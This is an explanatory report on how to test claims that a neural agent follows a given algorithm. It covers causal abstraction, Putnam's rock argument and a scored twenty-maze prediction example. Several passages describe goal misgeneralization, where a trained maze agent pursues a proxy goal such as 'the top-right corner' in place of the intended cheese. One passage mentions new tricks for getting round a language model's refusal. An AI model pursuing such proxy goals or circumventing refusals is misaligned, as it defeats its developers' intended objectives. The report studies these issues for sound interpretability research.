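# Predicting behaviour under new conditions as a test of which algorithm an agent follows

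## What does it mean to say that an agent follows an algorithm?

An algorithm attribution is the claim that an agent's behaviour comes from a stated step-by-step procedure or rule. Examples are "this chess program searches several moves ahead", "this rat turns left at every junction" and "this network heads for the coin". The claim is easy to check for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the procedure down. Nobody did that for the rat, or for a network that learned its behaviour in training, so the attribution is a hypothesis formed by watching the agent or examining its insides, and it may tell us very little.

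Many of these agents are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights. Large language models have billions of weights (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*).

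An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the actions it takes. In a video game, the observation might be the picture on the screen and the action a button press. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy. The agent acts, some outcomes bring a numerical reward, and an update procedure changes the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Although the reward shapes the weights, the trained network need not contain anything that represents the reward or the object that brought it.

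The training distribution is the set of situations in which the policy learned, together with how often each occurred. Situations outside it are out-of-distribution. Researchers often use procedurally generated environments, which are games whose levels a program builds from random seeds, so that they can always produce new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels. Good scores on new levels are therefore evidence that an agent has not merely memorised its training levels. But the new levels came from the same distribution as the old ones, with the coin always at the far right, so testing on any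 number of them cannot show what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

### Function and algorithm

The usual vocabulary for separating what a system computes from how it computes it comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine, using a supermarket cash register as the example. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition has the properties we expect of a bill, such as a total that does not depend on the order of the goods. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to get from input to output, for instance Arabic numerals and adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil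 may run the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware.

A function, in this sense, specifies which output goes with each input, but not how to get from one to the other. Someone adding 47 and 35 by the column method adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and arrives at 82. Someone who starts at 47 and counts up thirty-five times also gets 82. The two methods agree on every pair of whole numbers, so no list of correct sums, however long, could show which one a person used. Mistakes could show it, because a person who forgets to carry gets 72, while a person who loses count by one gets 81 or 83. Marr made the same observation about vision, writing that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first proposal for how the brain matches the images from the two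 eyes because of evidence from perceptual experiments, but they kept their account of what the brain computes.

For an agent, the function is the policy, and the algorithm is the procedure that the trained agent runs to produce an action from an observation. This report always uses "algorithm" in this sense. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) discusses writers who instead apply Marr's levels to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" means the training method.

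Small networks can learn the same function through what are perhaps two different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with 59 numbers instead of 12. They reported two procedures, both of which place each number at a point on a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. The "Pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two points and finds which slice of the disc contains it. For inputs a and b, the Clock gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The Pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With 59 numbers this factor is never exactly zero, so in theory both procedures always pick the right answer. But the factor is very small when a and b are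 on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and a small error can then change the Pizza's answer.

That fragility appeared when Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the trained networks' number representations, which normally use several at once. With three circles left, the network they had labelled Clock still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and zero at particular differences between a and b, as expected from the formula.

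Researchers disagree about whether these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining several coarse groupings of the numbers. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a graph neighbour by neighbour and is the same method whether the programmer stores the waiting points in a queue or in a linked list. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc-shaped pattern of first-layer activity in both kinds. They conclude that the Clock mechanism does not arise naturally in practice. The disagreement is partly factual, about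 what happens inside those networks, and partly about how much two procedures may differ in detail and still count as one. The table of correct sums settles neither part. Anyone who says that an agent follows a particular algorithm has to state how much detail the claim covers.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent follows algorithm A" can express at least three claims, and people slide between them.

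- **The record:** in every situation observed so far, the agent did what A prescribes.
- **New situations:** the agent would also do what A prescribes in situations that nobody has yet tried.
- **The insides:** the agent's internal states pass through A's steps, so that for each intermediate result in A something inside the agent carries that result, and what happens next depends on it.

The claim that an agent follows an algorithm can be about its recorded behaviour, its behaviour in new situations, or its internal workings. A claim about recorded behaviour only summarises data, while a claim about new situations can be false even if the algorithm fits the record perfectly. To separate claims about behaviour from claims about internal workings, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful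 if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal mechanisms.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits that give the same outputs but compute them differently. Each circuit takes two pairs of items and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. In the first circuit, one component checks the first pair, another checks the second, and a third compares the results. The second circuit also has a component that checks the first pair, but no other component uses the result. Instead, a separate component computes the answer directly from all four items. If each item has two possible values, there are sixteen possible inputs, and the circuits agree on all of them. But if we flip the result of the first-pair check without changing the input,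 the first circuit's answer flips and the second's stays the same.

Even if a network gives the same output as algorithm A on every possible input, this doesn't show that it carries out A's steps internally. Finding A's steps inside the network on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee anything about unfamiliar ones, since the network might go through those steps only on the narrow range of inputs that someone examined. Any claim about internal steps also depends on a choice of which internal states count as which steps. If that choice is free enough, almost any network can count as running almost any algorithm.

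In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in randomly generated mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Two rules the mouse might follow are "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner". Both prescribe the same moves and earn the same reward in every training maze, so watching the mouse in more mazes of this kind would not reveal which rule it follows. If "go to the cheese" is the intended rule, then "go to the top-right corner" is a proxy rule, meaning one that produces the same behaviour as the intended rule in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

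Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this ambiguity precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally therefore loses no reward in such levels. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not change the outcome of training, because training rarely finds the best policy, only one within some margin of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin (with total reward scaled to run from 0 to 1), a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still fall within the margin.

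"It goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" are both true of a mouse that has mastered its training mazes. But if the cheese is moved to the bottom-left corner, the two descriptions predict different routes, and at most one is right. Both may be wrong, because other rules could also fit the training behaviour. Langosco and colleagues mention, for example, that an agent that runs right in CoinRun might be heading for the wall at the end of the level. "Goal" here is shorthand for a decision rule that yields predictions, so none of this depends on whether the mouse wants anything.

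### What a shorter algorithm adds

Every neural network certainly follows at least one algorithm, its forward pass. The network multiplies the observation by the first layer's weights, applies a fixed operation to the results, passes them to the next layer, and so on until it outputs an action. The forward pass correctly describes the network's recorded behaviour, its behaviour in new situations and its internal computation. In Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, the forward pass uses 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image), according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

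Few people would accept this as an explanation of how the mouse finds its way. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that the weights and elementary operations describe a network completely, but that nobody they know feels they understand how it tells a cat from a dog. They think the description lacks compactness. They contrast it with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. They doubt that networks which recognise images or play Go can be described as compactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, and explicitly conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. We can test whether a particular agent follows a particular short rule without settling this general question.

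A short rule such as "go to the corner" is easier to use than the forward pass, because anyone can work out on paper where it leads in a maze that nobody has built yet. More importantly, the rule omits the position of the cheese, so it implies that moving the cheese will not change the mouse's route. The forward pass omits nothing, and predicting with it just means running the agent. The short rule can tell us something about the mouse because its predictions could turn out to be wrong.

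Geiger and colleagues draw on the philosophy of explanation to reach a similar conclusion, that an account of an agent's competence is most useful when it allows accurate prediction of what the agent will do in new circumstances. The prediction criterion makes this a requirement, so that attributing an algorithm to an agent is informative only if the attribution predicts what the agent does after changes to its environment or internal states of a kind that nobody used in training the agent or in forming the attribution. Psychologists who study animals and people rely on such attributions, as do interpretability researchers who study the internals of networks, and AI safety researchers who ask, as in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), when a trained model is itself an optimizer and what its objective will be.

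## Why might such a statement say nothing?

Under a more lenient standard than the prediction criterion, an agent follows an algorithm if someone can pair the agent's internal states with the algorithm's steps so that they occur in the right order. Philosophers applied this standard to physical objects decades ago and found that an ordinary rock can meet it for almost any program.

### The rock and the wall

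Hilary Putnam gave the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through it in detail. A finite-state automaton is a simple abstract machine with a list of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.

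Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in the same complete physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. We can divide this period into seven one-minute intervals and let s1 be the set of all physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. These sets do not overlap, because no state recurs. We then define a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6", and pair a with A and b with B. During the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

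The recipe doesn't depend on anything special about the rock or the automaton. For an automaton with a different run, we group the intervals differently. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, since on that theory the rock would have a mind too. The more modest lesson for algorithm attributions is that if "it runs this automaton" is true of everything, we learn nothing about a rock from being told that it runs the automaton.

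In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first appearing in 1990, Searle (2002) makes a similar claim about the wall behind his back. He argues that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the word-processing program WordStar, so under the right description the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program. Searle concludes that observers assign computational states to physical things rather than discover them there.

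### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only seven minutes of the rock's history. To implement an automaton, a system that was in a state paired with A would have to go on to a state paired with B, however it got into the first state. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, if someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Second, an automaton usually has states that a particular run never visits. If its rules also include "C leads to D", something in the rock has to correspond to C and lead to D, and Putnam's construction doesn't provide it. In Chalmers's terms, the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, which is the sequence of states on one run.

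Chalmers goes on to show that a system can easily satisfy even the stronger requirement. Suppose it contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever one sets it. With the dial at 1, we can pair the clock's successive states with the automaton's run from its starting state. If this run misses some state, we pair that state with "clock at the beginning, dial at 2" and continue from there, using as many dial positions as necessary. Every transition then holds, including those that never happened, because if the dial had been at 2, the clock would have carried the system through the right sequence.

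Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting, as each of their states has only one possible future. A clock can't imitate an automaton that responds to inputs, since it does the same thing whatever the input is. But a system that already gives the right outputs can imitate one if it also keeps a record of all its inputs, because we can pair each possible record with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. For example, suppose a machine outputs zero whatever number we give it. If we add a dial and a notebook listing the inputs so far, the machine counts as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero in either case.

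To exclude the notebook, Chalmers requires the states to have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, like the cells of a spreadsheet, and each component has a rule that gives its next value from the current values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and every combination of values, including those that never occur, would lead to the right next values. The notebook trick would now require impossibly large records. A region's next value may depend on all the other regions, so each region would have to copy the contents of every other region at every step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers would like to exclude even systems with such records, perhaps by requiring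 one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

The requirement that components occupy separate regions is essential. If any function of the system's whole state can serve as "component 1", and any other such function as "component 2", the components are separate only in name. Chalmers shows that the conditions for implementing the combinatorial automaton then reduce to those for the simple one.

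Not everyone accepts this reply. Searle had already allowed that a tighter definition of computation, which required causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the result that everything runs every program, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer's interpretation. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers. Shagrir asks whether any account of implementation can avoid the result that one system implements several automata at once. Chalmers accepts that many systems do. Much of this dispute is about minds. Someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do next can more easily agree with Chalmers that transitions that did not happen matter, since those are the ones left to predict.

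### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers use a version of the correspondence that includes such hypothetical transitions from the start. It is called causal abstraction. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Let L (for low-level) be the network and H (for high-level) the algorithm. Running a model means working out all its variables in order, from inputs to output. An intervention i changes the rules, in the simplest case by fixing a variable at some value, and L_i is the network after that change. A function τ translates complete states of the network into complete states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues state the core condition as

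τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and we must end up in the same place.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not fix where in the network each variable of the algorithm sits. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, also assigns each variable its own group of network units, much as Chalmers assigns each component its own region.

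Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with the first of their two circuits for comparing pairs. Label its inputs A1 to A4 (each 0 or 1), its checks of the first and second pair B1 and B2, and its answer C. B1, B2 and C are each the output of an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The network that implements it has inputs x1 to x4 and a first hidden layer of four units:

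- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
- h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both zero, and otherwise one of them is 1. Write p for h1 + h2 and q for h3 + h4. After a second hidden layer, the output is y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), which we read as "yes" when it is zero. (The 0.99 has to enter with a minus sign, or two differing pairs would give "no".)

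| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

To align the two models, we match B1 to h1 and h2 together, so that B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and match B2 to h3 and h4 in the same way. Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is "no". If we then overwrite h1 and h2 with 0 and 0, the values they take on an input whose first pair matches, the output y becomes 0 and the network's answer changes to "yes". The corresponding change in the circuit sets B1 to 1, and C changes to 1 as well.

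An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, replaces part of one run's internal state with the state from a run on another input. The match here covers only values that some input produces. If we set h1 to 1,000 while the second pair differs, y is 8.01 and the network answers "no", although both pairs still differ.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they tend to spread each piece of information over many units, and each unit helps represent several things. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained on this same comparison of pairs, in which researchers could find no groups of units that matched the circuit's variables. They found a match after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in that space. An alignment map is a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that parts of the new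 description can stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, researchers apply the map, overwrite the coordinates assigned to that variable, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue.

An alignment map can make a circuit count as running an algorithm that it doesn't seem to run, as the second circuit in Geiger and colleagues' example shows. In that circuit, D1 is the unused check of the first pair, and D2 is the component that computes the answer. We can define a new variable that is 1 when D1 equals D2. On every input, it has the same value as a check of the second pair. If we let it count as B2, and D1 as B1, the second circuit has all the variables of the first, and the equation holds. But interventions then become strange. To set B1 to 0, we have to fix D1 at 0 and also rewire D2 so that it ignores the first pair. Geiger and colleagues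 acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit does not really run the first circuit's algorithm, but their definition allows it to count as doing so if the permitted class of maps is wide enough.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens when the class has no limits at all. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values obtained from actual inputs, possibly in combination, which is the version of causal abstraction that researchers normally test. The assumptions are:

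1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable by some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one unit, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
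5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these is outlandish, although the second and third can fail. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore computer rounding, transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) almost surely satisfy the second before any training.

The proof builds the alignment map layer by layer. Only countably many activation patterns can arise at a layer before anyone intervenes on it, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. So we can choose a map under which each coordinate identifies the entire pattern. From any one coordinate, we can then look up everything the algorithm would have computed so far and read off the value of the variable we assigned to it.

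Interventions mix coordinates from different runs, and most of these mixtures match no pattern that the network produces by itself. The map is still undefined for these mixtures, so we can choose where it sends them. We work out what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and map the mixture to an activation pattern from which the rest of the network produces that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists, and there are enough of them that no two mixtures need to share one. The network now responds correctly to every intervention, because we ran the algorithm ourselves and built the results into the map.

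This is close to the notebook trick because every coordinate carries a complete record. In Chalmers's physical systems, such records soon become too large to fit in the universe. Here they need no extra space, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. The coordinates are formally separate, but each is an arbitrary function of the whole layer, a freedom Chalmers had to rule out.

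A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They compared three kinds: the identity, which uses individual units as they are; linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activation space; and non-linear maps, which are reversible neural networks. They scored each map by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

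One task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger sizes, 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. But with non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent at every size for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the proof does not apply. A model that cannot do the task can still score highly because the score measures what the network does after the map has altered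 its activations.

On the task of comparing pairs, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent on small networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, all three kinds of map stayed at around 50 per cent, even on trained networks. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it can be to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. Still, a map matched an untrained language model perfectly to a sensible algorithm, so a perfect score by itself can't be evidence that a network learned that algorithm.

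Sutter and colleagues tested the learned maps on examples held back from fitting, the usual safeguard against overfitting, in which a flexible map simply memorises the examples used to fit it. They report that the maps also worked on this unseen data. They leave the cause open, but a plausible explanation is that the map learns to recognise the sentence pattern from the untrained activations and to steer the output accordingly, which would work just as well on new sentences of the same sort. However, accuracy on the test sentences was low when they had no names in common with the sentences used for fitting.

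### Many algorithms in one small network

The problem can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example uses two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and tried both orders in which interpretability researchers usually work.

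Starting with location, they tested the network's sub-networks one at a time, deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a sub-network as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per sub-network, or 45,543 in total. Starting with the algorithm, they took just two candidate ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of units that could carry the intermediate results. After discarding any mapping contained in a larger one, they found 159 with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

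Some of these explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what intermediate steps the network computes. But others attribute different intermediate steps to the network, and all the explanations pass the tests that researchers use to validate such claims.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a sub-network. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

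These are toy networks, and XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), so there was little behaviour to test an explanation against. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer rival explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid sub-networks in its last few layers alone. Nobody can do the full count for a language model, but it would be odd to assume that a language model has only one valid explanation.

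### Restricting the maps

The standard reply to the theorem is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. This blocks the proof, which depends on treating each activation pattern as a separate case, because a linear map such as a rotation applies the same transformation to every pattern.

There are some reasons to think linear maps are also the right ones. Layers work with weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that is available in linear form. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables in language models doing arithmetic, recalling facts and tracking grammar. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues' experiments also give some support. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task,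 while the most complex non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly throughout training.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but that is no evidence that networks store information linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some networks are known to violate it. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Someone who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network does not keep track of position. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps intuitively but say they cannot give a formal argument for them. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can do some of the computation itself.

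*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can combine causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and it shows this happening in experiments. More flexible maps increase the risk, and can make a network appear to run an algorithm that it doesn't. In one test, such a map made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't show that the real variable is missing. The network may represent it in a form that the map is too simple to capture, in which case the researcher can miss an algorithm that the network does run.

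Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption only where there is independent evidence for it in the particular case. One could instead require that a map pick out "natural" parts, but Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map at all, in a minimal sense that explains little. They propose to judge which maps explain well by how well they support generalization and prediction.

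## What does the prediction test require?

"It predicts what the agent does" is an easy standard to meet if one may pick the cases afterwards, reinterpret the rule, or compare its predictions with nothing. The prediction criterion therefore needs a procedure:

1. Fix the algorithm, the alignment map and the range of changes that the claim covers.
2. Derive what the agent should do under changes in that range, with probabilities.
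3. Choose changes of a kind that played no part in training the agent or in forming the claim.
4. Make the changes and record what the agent does.
5. Score the predictions against those of baseline predictors, which do not use the algorithm.

In symbols, an attribution consists of an algorithm A, an alignment map τ and a scope S, which is a set of possible perturbations. For each perturbation i in S, the attribution gives a probability P_A(y | i) to each thing y that the agent might do. A baseline predictor B gives its own probabilities, P_B(y | i). Suppose we make n novel perturbations and see the agent do y₁ under i₁, y₂ under i₂, and so on. The attribution's gain over the baseline, in bits, is

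G = log₂[P_A(y₁ | i₁) / P_B(y₁ | i₁)] + … + log₂[P_A(yₙ | iₙ) / P_B(yₙ | iₙ)].

The attribution is informative about S, relative to B, if A is simpler than the agent and the average gain over the novel perturbations in S is positive. We estimate that average from the sample of n perturbations that we try.

The idea that an explanation should cover cases other than the one at hand comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law explains the field's strength, and we can also use it to work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened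 it into a sheet. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, if we attribute an algorithm to the mouse, we should be able to predict what the mouse would do if the cheese were elsewhere.

### Fixing the claim in advance

Even a claim about outward behaviour needs a small alignment map to define "the corner" and "heading for it". If we are allowed to decide after the run that a mouse which stopped halfway was heading for the corner, the corner rule can hardly fail. For a claim about internal steps, the map determines which activations to overwrite. The danger of a test that can hardly fail is greater here, because any algorithm fits any network if the map is flexible enough.

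Restricting the maps reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Researchers usually find a map by searching for one that works on some set of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues warn that the variable it picks out may exist only on those inputs. Freezing the map and testing it on a different kind of input exposes this problem. A frozen map should keep working only if it picks out states that the network itself uses, so that unfamiliar inputs also put the network into the right states.

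Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give a similar reason for fitting nothing during the test. They study explanations that describe how much each input feature, such as a person's age or income, raises or lowers a model's output. To score an explanation, they add up the effects it lists and see how closely the sum matches the model's output on unseen data. In their main version, they adjust only the overall level. If they had instead fed the listed effects into a flexible learning program, the program might have recovered patterns that the explanation lacks, which would have inflated the explanation's score. Adjusting an alignment map during the test can likewise give an algorithm credit for accuracy that came from the adjustment.

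We also have to state a rule's scope beforehand, because most rules hold only within limits. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring until it is stretched too far. That failure doesn't count against the law if we claimed only that it covers moderate stretches. But if we narrow the claim each time a prediction fails, no result can count against it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask interpretability researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions the claim covers, and which rival hypotheses their evidence cannot separate. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If overwriting some activations makes the model refuse, we know that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not yet that it would work against a new trick for getting round the refusal.

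A claim that an agent follows a particular algorithm must also state an error rate. Few agents follow a short rule every time, so a claim that allows no errors will fail at once. But without some limit on errors, no behaviour could count against the claim. This is why step 2 requires probabilities.

### Changes of a new kind

Machine learning models are usually tested on new samples from the training distribution, and the mouse's training mazes have already shown the weakness of this. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe an equivalent problem inside a network. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become either "el doctor" or "la doctora". In its toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. Someone finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word. The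 neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to males, in which case the model uses the gender given in the sentence. On data like the training data, the neuron's activity fits both readings, however many sentences are tested. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male nurse or a female doctor.

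Two rules that assign the same probabilities throughout the training distribution have the same gain under the formula, whatever the sample size. A change counts as new in kind if it breaks a regularity that held in all the earlier cases, such as the cheese being at the top right. It must be new to the agent's training, because training may have made several different rules agree on the cases it covered. It must also be new to whoever attributed the rule to the agent, because they chose the rule to fit the cases they had seen.

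Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can do the pair-comparison task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, perhaps by checking each pair and then comparing the results. If the child follows this algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they fail, we would have to give up the claim that they follow the general algorithm, though they may still have followed a procedure that works for faces.

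A new condition helps decide between two rules only if they predict different behaviour in it. Repainting the maze walls also breaks a regularity, but both the corner rule and the cheese rule predict that the mouse will carry on as before, so the result cannot favour either. As Kästner and Crook (2024) report in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably not have agreed so well if it were false. More mazes of the training kind would therefore not test the corner rule severely. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at them, weighing them and picking them up do not.

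The change should also affect the outcome only through the variable it is meant to change, as Hitchcock and Woodward require of an ideal intervention. If moving the cheese to the bottom-left corner also meant opening a shorter route there, a mouse that went to that corner might be following the cheese or taking the shorter route.

### Twenty mazes

Suppose an agent has learned to solve mazes in which the goal was always in the top-right corner, and we want to compare two rules it might be following, "go to the top-right corner" and "go to the goal". We build 20 new mazes with the goal in other places. In each maze, the routes to the goal and to the top-right corner split at a junction, and we record which way the agent turns.

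Before running the agent, we allow each rule some error. The corner rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to the turn towards the old corner, the goal rule assigns it 0.1, and a coin-flip baseline assigns it 0.5. The agent then heads for the old corner in 17 mazes and for the goal in 3.

Each turn towards the old corner raises the corner rule's score relative to the coin by log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. Each turn towards the goal lowers it by log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.32 bits. The goal rule is scored the same way, with the two turns swapped. The table also includes a version of the corner rule that allows almost no error.

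| Predictor | Probability of old corner | Bits from 17 corner turns | Bits from 3 goal turns | Gain over the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner rule | 0.9 | +14.42 | −6.97 | +7.45 |
| Corner rule, overconfident | 0.99 | +16.75 | −16.93 | −0.18 |
| Goal rule | 0.1 | −39.47 | +2.54 | −36.93 |

The corner rule gains about 7.5 bits over the baseline, so it gave the observed turns about 175 times the probability that the coin gave them. The goal rule loses about 36.9 bits. The overconfident version of the corner rule makes the same guess as the ordinary version in every maze, so counting correct guesses would not distinguish them. But the overconfident version does slightly worse than the coin because it treated three of the observed turns as nearly impossible.

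The test rules out some alternatives better than others. An agent that turned at random would choose the old corner in 17 or more of the 20 mazes in only about 0.13 per cent of experiments, and one that followed the goal rule would almost never do so. But an agent whose rule was "keep going up and to the right" might easily produce the same result. We also put the goal in various places, because twenty mazes with the goal always at the bottom left would be closer to one test repeated twenty times.

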